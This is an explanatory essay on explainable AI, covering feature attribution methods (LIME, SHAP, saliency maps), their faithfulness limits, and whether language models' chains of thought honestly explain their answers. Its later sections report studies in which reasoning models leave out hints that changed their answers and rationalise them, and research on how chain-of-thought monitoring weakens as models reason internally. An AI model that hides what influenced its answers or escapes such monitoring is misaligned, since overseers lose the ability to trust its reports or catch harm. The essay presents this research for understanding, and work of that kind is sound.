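# Whether explainable AI delivers the trust and value expected of it, and whether the public will stop caring how AI works inside

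## What explainable AI is and what people expect from it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain why AI systems do what they do. Its products range from small models that a person can check with pencil and paper to programs that test a large model without examining its internals and list the inputs that seemed to affect its output. Funders hope these explanations will let people understand AI systems, trust them when they deserve it, make better decisions with their help, and hold someone accountable when the systems go wrong.

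The example of a loan refusal introduces most of the vocabulary. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software uses her income, debts, record of late payments and several dozen other items to estimate the chance that she will not repay. The estimate is above the bank's limit, so a loan officer sends her a refusal.

### Models and explanations

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The bank's model can be a black box without being secret. Its *internals*, the parameters and intermediate computations that turn an input into an output, may consist of hundreds of small decision trees whose results the software adds together. An engineer could print every tree and still not know why the model rated this applicant poorly. Opacity also depends on who is looking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position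 paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between opacity to a model's developers, to experts in the subject it deals with, and to ordinary users.

The bank has two ways to supply reasons. It can keep the model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. For scores like this one, a common form is a *feature attribution*, which assigns each input feature a contribution to one output. For example, her late payments might have raised the estimated risk by nine percentage points and her debts by six, while her long employment lowered it by four. Or the bank can switch to an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. An example is a scorecard of ten lines, each adding or subtracting points. The officer could go through it with the applicant without needing a second method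 to explain it.

The *faithfulness* of a post-hoc explanation is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computed. The nine points for late payments may sound right to everyone in the bank and still be wrong about the model. Afroogh and colleagues think this problem is unavoidable. They reason that if a simpler stand-in matched the original model completely, people could understand the original too, and it would never have been a black box. They conclude that an explanation of a real black box must either differ from the model somewhere or be of unknown faithfulness. The argument is strong against any explanation that claims to reproduce a whole model. It is weaker against a limited explanation of a single decision, which can leave out nearly everything about the model and still be right that late payments were the deciding factor.

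Two more terms apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that such a model writes before its answer. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out from a model's internals which computations produce its behaviour. None of this vocabulary is settled. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles reporting user studies, notes that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably.

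### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a person's confidence in a system, whether or not the system deserves it. *Trustworthiness* consists of the qualities of the system and of the people who run it that would justify that confidence. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, whether or not one trusts it. One can easily be present without the others. For example, a loan officer may distrust the software but follow it every time because the bank's rules leave little choice.

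*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) proposes exact definitions of the first two notions. It holds that trust requires having something to lose. The officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. People also trust a model to do something specific, such as be accurate or treat races equally, which the paper calls a contract. They may reasonably trust it to do one and not the other. Trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and the paper proposes testing this by making the model worse or better and seeing whether people's trust changes. An officer who trusts the software because the screen looks expensive will still trust it after someone breaks the model, so that trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent.

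An explanation alone does not create warranted trust. According to Jacovi and Miller, the reader must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the reader's prior idea of good reasoning on the subject. A person who knows nothing about lending can follow a ten-line scorecard perfectly and still have no idea whether it is sensible. Jacovi and Miller also allow for trust based on a record of results, as with a doctor known for correct diagnoses. Even a trustworthy system does not always win trust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which people's own expertise and personality predicted how much they trusted AI.

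Reliance has to be judged separately from trust. *Overreliance* is following a system's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. If the bank's model is correct on 90 applications out of 100, an officer who always agrees with it will also be correct on 90, but will have accepted all ten of its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured reliance and warns against inferring appropriate reliance from trust or from simple agreement with the machine. Officers may report more confidence in a survey after seeing explanations without being any better at catching the model's mistakes.

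### From MYCIN to DARPA

People wanted explanations from AI before today's systems existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It used if-then rules that its builders had acquired from medical experts. One rule was that if an organism stains gram-negative and is round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how doctors could question the program. When MYCIN asked for information, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the numbered rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions already established listed separately from those still open. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Because MYCIN printed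 the same rules it used to reach its conclusions, there was little doubt that its explanations were faithful to its reasoning.

The explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, a command first displayed the current rule in programming code. The team translated the rules into English after noticing that doctors might find them useful too. They later listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion is an awkward reason, because a persuasive explanation can make both good and bad advice convincing. The chapter ties persuasion to responsibility, since doctors answer morally and legally for what they do on a program's recommendation and so have to know why it is appropriate.

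Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), asked 146 physicians to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. More than half of these physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were not a representative sample of the profession, and the questionnaire recorded only what they said they wanted. Still, groups of doctors that differed in their expectations of computers did not differ in these demands.

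MYCIN was also an early example of how a faithful explanation can fail. One of its rules recommended combining two drugs against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Wallis and Shortliffe point out in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982) that the rule left out the reason, which is that the drugs strengthen each other. An expert would already know this, but a student who read the rule would see what the program had done without understanding why the treatment made medical sense.

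Systems of this kind were expensive to build and unreliable outside their narrow subjects. Researchers turned to machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data and builds its own internal representation of them. The new models worked better, but they had no hand-written rules to display as an explanation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, describes the loss of explainability as partly a result of AI's success.

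DARPA's stated goal was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because it includes distrusting a system that does not deserve trust. The agency wanted to help people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. It suggested three lines of work: deep-learning methods that learn more explainable features, interpretable models, and "model induction", which treats any model as a black box and infers a simpler, approximate one from its inputs and outputs. DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning and Aha illustrate in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) with a graph they call notional.

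The programme began in May 2017 with eleven development teams and one team working on the psychology of explanation, and ended in 2021. Gunning, who managed the programme, and Aha insisted that evaluators could not use an automatic score to determine whether an explanation was effective. People would have to perform tasks with and without explanations while the evaluators measured their satisfaction, mental picture of the system, performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

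### Four benefits and the people who want them

People hope for four things from explainable AI: warranted trust, better decisions, understanding, and accountability. They differ in how much they value each.

Developers mostly want to understand the system. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes their motive as quality assurance, which means testing a system, finding its faults and making it more robust. The bank's engineers would like to know whether the model has picked up a quirk of last year's data. Professional users such as the loan officer want to make better decisions, which requires knowing when to overrule the software, and they want to be able to trust it without being embarrassed later.

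The person refused did not choose the software and may never see it. According to *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, an affected user wants to know why an outcome occurred and what could change it. European law may give her a right to some of the answer. She wants accountability, and understanding is a means to it. Regulators want accountability too, but across thousands of cases and often long after the event. They do not always consider the other groups. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, observe that the European Union's AI Act places its duties chiefly on the organisations that build and deploy AI systems and contains little about the needs of the clinicians or loan officers who use them.

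An explanation that serves one of these groups can be useless to another. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) examines a bank's fraud detector, which scores about 4.2 million transactions a day on 87 features. Compliance officers and regulators require tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct why the system blocked a given payment. Such logs don't help the analysts who have a queue of flagged payments to review. They need a few clear reasons quickly, so that they can overrule the system where it is wrong, but those reasons wouldn't be enough to prove to a regulator what happened.

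People likewise need different explanations of the loan decision. An engineer can use a table of 87 contributions to three decimal places, but the applicant probably can't. It helps her more to be told, "You would have been approved with two fewer late payments", though that doesn't help an engineer who suspects that the model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. The wrong explanation can also do harm. Preece and colleagues warn that technical displays, such as heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected a classification, can make a system seem alien to lay users and put them off it, while a display that highlights plausible features may merely confirm what they already believed. Calling a system explainable is therefore not very informative without specifying who the explanation is for and what purpose it serves.

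### Two questions and a chain of links

Whether explanations deliver the four benefits is a separate question from whether the public will keep caring how AI works inside. Some expect that concern to fade once people can rely on track records and institutions. People could still want explanations that fail to deliver these benefits. Engineers and courts could also still need explanations after the public stops asking for them.

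Whether explanations deliver depends on a chain with five links: the model, the explanation, the person who reads it, the decision that person takes, and the affected person's chance to challenge it. The last of these is *contestability*, the practical ability to dispute a decision and have it changed. DARPA's evaluations followed the middle of the chain, from the explanation through the user's understanding to the user's performance. Success at one link guarantees nothing about the next, and the loan shows how each can give way while the others hold:

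1. The model counts a gap in employment as a sign of risk, although the applicant was on parental leave. The explanation reports this correctly, the officer sees the mistake, and she gets her loan.
2. The model is sound and scored her down for late payments, but the attribution blames her income. The officer reads it accurately and passes it on. The bank hears her appeal in good faith, and she arrives with payslips.
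3. The attribution is faithful and puts most of the weight on the number of her recent credit applications. The officer takes this to mean that other banks have turned her down, which nothing in the file shows.
4. The officer understands perfectly well that the score rests on a debt she has since repaid, and refuses her anyway, because overruling the software means filling in a form and there are forty files waiting.
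5. The refusal was reasonable on the file as it stood, and the letter gives her the true reason in plain words: a default that, as she can prove, belongs to someone else of the same name. Nobody at the bank has the authority to reopen the case.

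## Whether explanations of scores and classifications describe the model

The loan applicant brought payslips to her appeal because an attribution had wrongly traced her score to her income instead of her late payments. It is hard to say how often this happens, because nobody knows a black-box model's true reasons and so can't check the explanation against them. Researchers have therefore tested explanation methods on models whose behaviour they control, or have worked out mathematically what an attribution can reveal. Most of this work concerns models that score or classify cases; language models need other methods.

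### How LIME and SHAP divide the credit

Two methods dominate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. It works in five steps:

1. The program describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, for instance by greying out patches.
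3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a handful of parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

If *f* is the black box, *g* the simple model, *z* an altered copy, *z′* the list of parts it still contains and π(*z*) its weight, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

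$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

while using no more than a set number of parts. The linear model has to match the black box only near the case in question. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that even this can fail. The parts may be too crude (no set of patches can explain a model that calls sepia photographs "retro"), or the black box may bend too sharply around the case for any straight line to follow. When they tried LIME on models simple enough for them to know which features mattered, it recovered more than 90 per cent of them. The random copies bring some instability of their own, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results.

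Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The share of feature *i*, its Shapley value, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

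where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the software knows only the features in *S*. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the prediction moves when feature *i* appears, and average that movement over every possible order.

SHAP's authority rests largely on a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes to depend on it as much or more. LIME's usual weights can violate the first or the third. But the proof assumes that *v* is already defined, so someone has to decide what counts as the model's prediction when only the applicant's income is given. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the software has to fill them in.

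### One loan and two main reasons

Suppose the bank's model uses two features, income and a gap in employment. The average risk is 0.20 and the applicant's is 0.60, so the explanation divides the difference of 0.40 between the two features. The table shows the predictions under two ways of filling in the missing feature.

| What the software knows | Filled in from applicants who share the known feature | Filled in from all applicants |
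|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Employment gap only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Share for income** | **0.25** | **0.10** |
| **Share for the gap** | **0.15** | **0.30** |

In the middle column, income adds 0.30 if the software receives it first (from 0.20 to 0.50) and 0.20 if it receives it second (from 0.40 to 0.60), an average of 0.25. The employment gap adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, an average of 0.15. In the right-hand column, income adds 0.10 in either order and the gap adds 0.30. The model and its prediction are the same in both columns, but the bank's letter would give income as the main reason based on the middle column and the employment gap based on the right-hand one.

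Correlation between the features makes this possible. Suppose the model assigns people with her income a risk of 0.20 if they have no gap and 0.60 if they have one. If three in four applicants on her income have gaps, knowing only her income gives an average risk of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. If only one in four of all applicants has a gap, filling in the gap from all applicants gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. The figure for the gap can move the other way, because drawing incomes from all applicants creates combinations the bank has never seen, such as top earners with long gaps, and the model may rate these as very risky. If income and gaps were independent, applicants on her income would have gaps as often as everyone else, and the two columns would be identical.

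Both choices are defensible. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the first and offer the second as a shortcut that is easier to compute. The second involves running the model on descriptions of people who may not exist. The first also has a drawback. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier analyses in which it gave large shares to completely irrelevant features. An applicant who receives only the finished shares cannot tell which choice produced them.

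### Saliency maps and what drives them

For images, an attribution is usually a *saliency map*, a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that a map, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph, can look as convincing for a model that has learned nothing as for a trained one.

They proposed two tests. The first replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a model on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained model. If the map stays the same, it can't be describing what the model learned. The simplest method, the gradient, passed both tests, as did a coarser method called GradCAM. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter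 the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that contains no model. Two other methods, including integrated gradients, had mixed results. The signs of their attributions became scrambled as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a viewer could easily have missed the change.

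These verdicts depend partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Developers now run randomisation tests on new methods, with very different results. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from a method called SplitLRP stayed almost identical, with similarity scores of 0.99 or higher, after the network's last three feed-forward layers were randomised. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), randomising all the parameters changed the maps so much that the regions selected before and after overlapped by only about 4 per cent. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a 2024 refinement that makes the test more stable by averaging it over noisy copies of each image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*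 (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

A harder test is whether a saliency map can distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is merely present in the image. In a well-known demonstration from 2019, a saliency method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the model was using the watermark as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, recreated that situation with controls. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats carried a translucent watermark; in the second, half of each did; in the third, none did. The watermark helped to tell the animals apart only in the first version, and the networks trained on that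 version learned to use it.

Across five attribution methods, the maps gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue or noise in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. For several methods, reversing the number code for brightness, which leaves the picture unchanged, made the area's importance fall below average.

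Some of the credit given to the watermark in networks that had never seen one may have been accurate, because those networks performed worse on watermarked pictures. The comparison between clue and noise, which is the one that matters for finding shortcuts, doesn't have this problem. The study covered only photographs and one type of network, and it did not test LIME.

### Methods that contradict one another

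Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying six methods to models trained on four datasets. On records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on data about 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each, and stronger still on news text, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same rank in both explanations. On images,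 LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient-based methods had a correlation of practically zero when compared pixel by pixel.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a Shapley value describes the distance from an average case, so the two can differ and both be right. But people still have to pick one. In a second study, Krishna's team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose the SHAP variant in 67 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and a method called gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor basis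 for choosing, because a developer who always prefers the expected explanation will never find out that the model is doing something unexpected. The paper also reports that 86 per cent of practitioners had no principled way of settling such conflicts in their own work, but that figure comes from only 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. When the methods agree, developers don't have to choose between them, but the explanations can still be wrong because two methods can share an error.

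### What an attribution leaves open

A refused applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to the decision than about whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using an attribution to answer that question can be no better than guessing. Many people nonetheless assume that if the attribution shows income pushed the risk up, more income should bring it down.

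Their theorem covers any method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. The shares it assigns to features must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and if a model sums the separate effects of its features, each feature must get the share it would get alone. A person might use such an attribution to decide whether a model lowers or raises the predicted risk as income rises near the applicant's value. The person's worst-case chance of being right about models that lower it and worst-case chance of being right about models that raise it never add up to more than one, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

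The proof relies on SHAP's baseline, which compares the applicant with people across the whole range of incomes. Her attribution therefore depends on how the model treats people quite unlike her. One can fix the model's behaviour near her in any way, then adjust it elsewhere to give income any chosen share. Income can have a share of 0.25 both in a model that would raise her score if she earned more and in one that would lower it. The proof requires models flexible enough to be adjusted this way, such as ordinary neural networks. The usual reading is correct for linear models, which lack that flexibility.

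To test whether the worst case is common, Bilodeau's team also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting the direction of a change and at detecting whether a feature mattered nearby. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

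Bilodeau and colleagues propose skipping the attribution and querying the model directly. A bank can rerun the application with the income raised in steps and see how the output changes. This takes few runs for one feature. The researchers estimate that establishing whether a model reacts to any joint change in ten pixels would take about 20,000 runs under favourable assumptions, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

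An attribution can also be right about the model and still give credit to a feature that carries no information about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to subtract the normal rise, leaving the part that signals disease. Statisticians use the term *suppressor* for a feature like age that improves the prediction but carries no information about the outcome. In the simplest version, the measured feature is *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂, where *Y* is the outcome and *X*₂ the suppressor. The best model is then *X*₁ + *X*₂, which gives both features equal weight. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a similar two-feature case. According to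 Haufe, LIME, integrated gradients and the common forms of SHAP all give credit to suppressors.

Because the model does use age, it is fair to call an explanation that ranks age as important faithful to the model. But *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why the system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Ranking a suppressor as important can answer the first question correctly and the second wrongly. Haufe and colleagues argue that people almost always want to draw conclusions about the second. A doctor who sees age high on the list may reject a sound model, and an auditor who finds weight on a protected attribute can't tell whether the model discriminates by it or uses it to cancel out a distortion in another feature. Common tests of faithfulness, which delete a feature and check whether performance falls, don't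 help, because deleting a suppressor also makes performance fall.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes one repair for this flaw, a method called PatternLocal. It starts from a local linear explanation such as LIME's and uses the relationships among the features in the data to convert the explanation's weights into a pattern that gives suppressors less importance. PatternLocal gave less false credit than competing methods on a benchmark of artificial images whose informative pixels the researchers knew in advance. Its performance is harder to establish on real records, where nobody knows which features are informative. Haufe also co-wrote the watermark study, so much of the recent criticism and the proposed repair come from the same circle of researchers.

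### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more radical conclusion in a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she holds that a post-hoc explanation cannot completely match the black box it explains. She argues that nobody in a court or a hospital should have to accept that mismatch when an interpretable model is available. Rudin disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features, such as a credit history. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

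Some figures in the study by Krishna and colleagues support her claim about accuracy, though the study was designed to test something else. On the German loan data, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does, was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a neural network and 75 per cent for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On the defendants' records, logistic regression and the neural network tied at 84 per cent. The datasets are small, with only 200 test cases for the loans, so the differences mean little, but the black boxes showed no clear advantage.

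Deep networks are far ahead on photographs and free text, however, and a scorecard of pixels would make no sense. Simple types of model can also be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no reader can follow a linear model with hundreds of features, and Krishna's team cites an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at catching mistakes.

Haufe and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Even with a model as simple as *X*₁ + *X*₂, a reader who takes the weights as a list of what predicts the disease will be wrong about age. They grant that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. Their objection also does not affect Rudin's point about faithfulness. The points on the scorecard are the ones that produced the score, so the applicant can at least check the sum. That is a strong reason to prefer simple models in lending, where they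 compete well on accuracy, but it does not help a hospital whose scanner software needs a deep network.

### Attribution as a debugging aid

Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want explainable AI researchers to stop trying to explain black boxes to users, accept that the field's tools, including attribution, are useful for debugging.

The best-known evidence comes from the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and twelve suspected that it was using the snow. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 suspected the snow. The experiment had no sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether LIME would also highlight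 snow that a model ignored, the kind of false alarm that Clark's team found in other methods.

A second experiment went further by checking the result against new data. A program that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" scored 94 per cent on held-out messages from the same collection but only 57 per cent on web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People untrained in machine learning then read LIME's explanations and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total, the retrained programs did much better on the web pages.

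This worked because of the check at the end. A developer can tolerate an attribution that is sometimes wrong because testing a false lead takes only a few minutes, but an applicant who receives one in a letter has no model to test it on. Sometimes the test is enough without an attribution. Clark and colleagues ran their networks on pictures where the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which confirmed without a heat map that the networks had learned the watermark shortcut.

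## Whether language models can be explained, by themselves or from their internals

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with a language model that reads the whole application and writes a recommendation. Before recommending a refusal, the model writes a chain of thought: the applicant missed two payments last year, her debts are rising, and her savings would barely cover one instalment. The loan officer now has reasons in plain English instead of a table of contributions, but they may be no more faithful than the table. The model generates its reasoning like any other text, one fragment at a time, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning describes the computation behind the refusal. To check whether it does, researchers either compare what the model writes with how it behaves or look for the reasons in its internals.

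### The hint test

The usual way to check a model's own account is to give it a reason that the researchers already know about. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, usually multiple choice, and record the answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
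4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

The result is a fraction:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

If a hint changes the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the rate is 25 per cent. The rate excludes the other 800 questions because their answers didn't change.

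The fraction is somewhat rough. Models sometimes change their answers between runs, so the hint may not have caused a few of the switches. Someone also has to decide whether a passing reference to the hint counts as mentioning it.

In one of the experiments Turpin and colleagues published in 2023, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then became more likely to answer (A) on new questions, and they gave plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this as part of the now extensive evidence that models rationalise their answers.

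Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave reasoning models the hint test. Most of the chains of thought left out a hint that had changed the answer, though later papers give different figures for how many mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* puts the rate at less than 20 per cent, while *Lie to Me* (2026) cites 39 per cent for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning models still do better than models without this training, according to the studies that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reviews.

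*Lie to Me* repeated the test on several families of models in 2026 and found large differences between them. In every family, the models were less likely to mention hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for the bank because social pressure is more common. If a loan officer types "this one looks weak to me" above the application, the model's refusal may cite only the late payments, even if the comment influenced it.

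The study also found that references to the hint appeared more often in a reasoning model's reasoning than in its final answer. An applicant who receives only the final answer therefore gets the less faithful of the two accounts.

Some researchers look for unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question and compared the reasoning behind them. In one comparison, the reasoning for opposite answers was 96 per cent as similar as the reasoning for matching answers, and its length did not differ. The steps stayed much the same, and only the closing statement of the deciding factor changed. GPT-4o was the one model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. Reasoning that fits "approve" and "refuse" almost equally well does little to explain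 either answer, although similarity is a crude measure because changing one sentence can legitimately reverse a conclusion.

Developers could also train models to mention what influenced them. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes one way to produce the training material. The researchers compare a model's answers with and without a hint, then have the reasoning rewritten to say whether the hint changed the answer. However, a model might learn to report only the kinds of hint used in training.

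### When the written steps matter

A chain of thought can also be complete and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for this by altering the chain, for example by deleting a step or by cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer immediately. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. If the model gives the same answer regardless, the written steps did not produce it. The study found that how much the steps matter depends on the difficulty of the task.

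*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing a reasoning step changed a model's answer, using four kinds of artificial task with 100 examples each. For three of the four models, the steps mattered most consistently when the evidence conflicted. With mixed film reviews, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", removing a step changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases for Claude Opus, 30 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-OSS, the figure was 43 per cent on artificial arithmetic problems, but the model took shortcuts on a standard set of school maths questions.

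The fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, needed its written steps at least 66 per cent of the time on every task, and always when judging one-word reviews. It got none of the answers right when it had to respond without reasoning, which is why it depended on those steps. This suggests that a model's written reasoning becomes less informative as the model gets better at answering without it.

### Complete explanations and useful warnings

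Even an incomplete chain of thought can help someone who is watching for trouble. In the hint test, a model can copy the hinted answer without writing anything about it. Longer tasks are harder to complete without writing anything down, because a model that cannot hold every step in its internal computation has to write some of them out, where a person or a second program can read them. If the bank found "approve this, the branch is short of its target" in a chain of thought, it would have learned something important, even if the text omitted three other influences. But it could not conclude from an innocent-looking chain that nothing improper had happened.

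Researchers at OpenAI define *monitorability* as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two properties that should reduce it: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains.

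Researchers found that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their steps, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

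Recent models fit this prediction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may therefore be becoming less useful both as an explanation and as a warning, which makes inspecting the internals more important.

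### Features and circuits

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as long lists of numbers called *activations*, which its simulated neurons produce. Anyone with the model's files can print these numbers, but it is difficult to work out what they mean. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept. Instead, according to Anthropic's summary of its research, a single neuron often seemed to represent many unrelated concepts, a phenomenon called *polysemanticity*.

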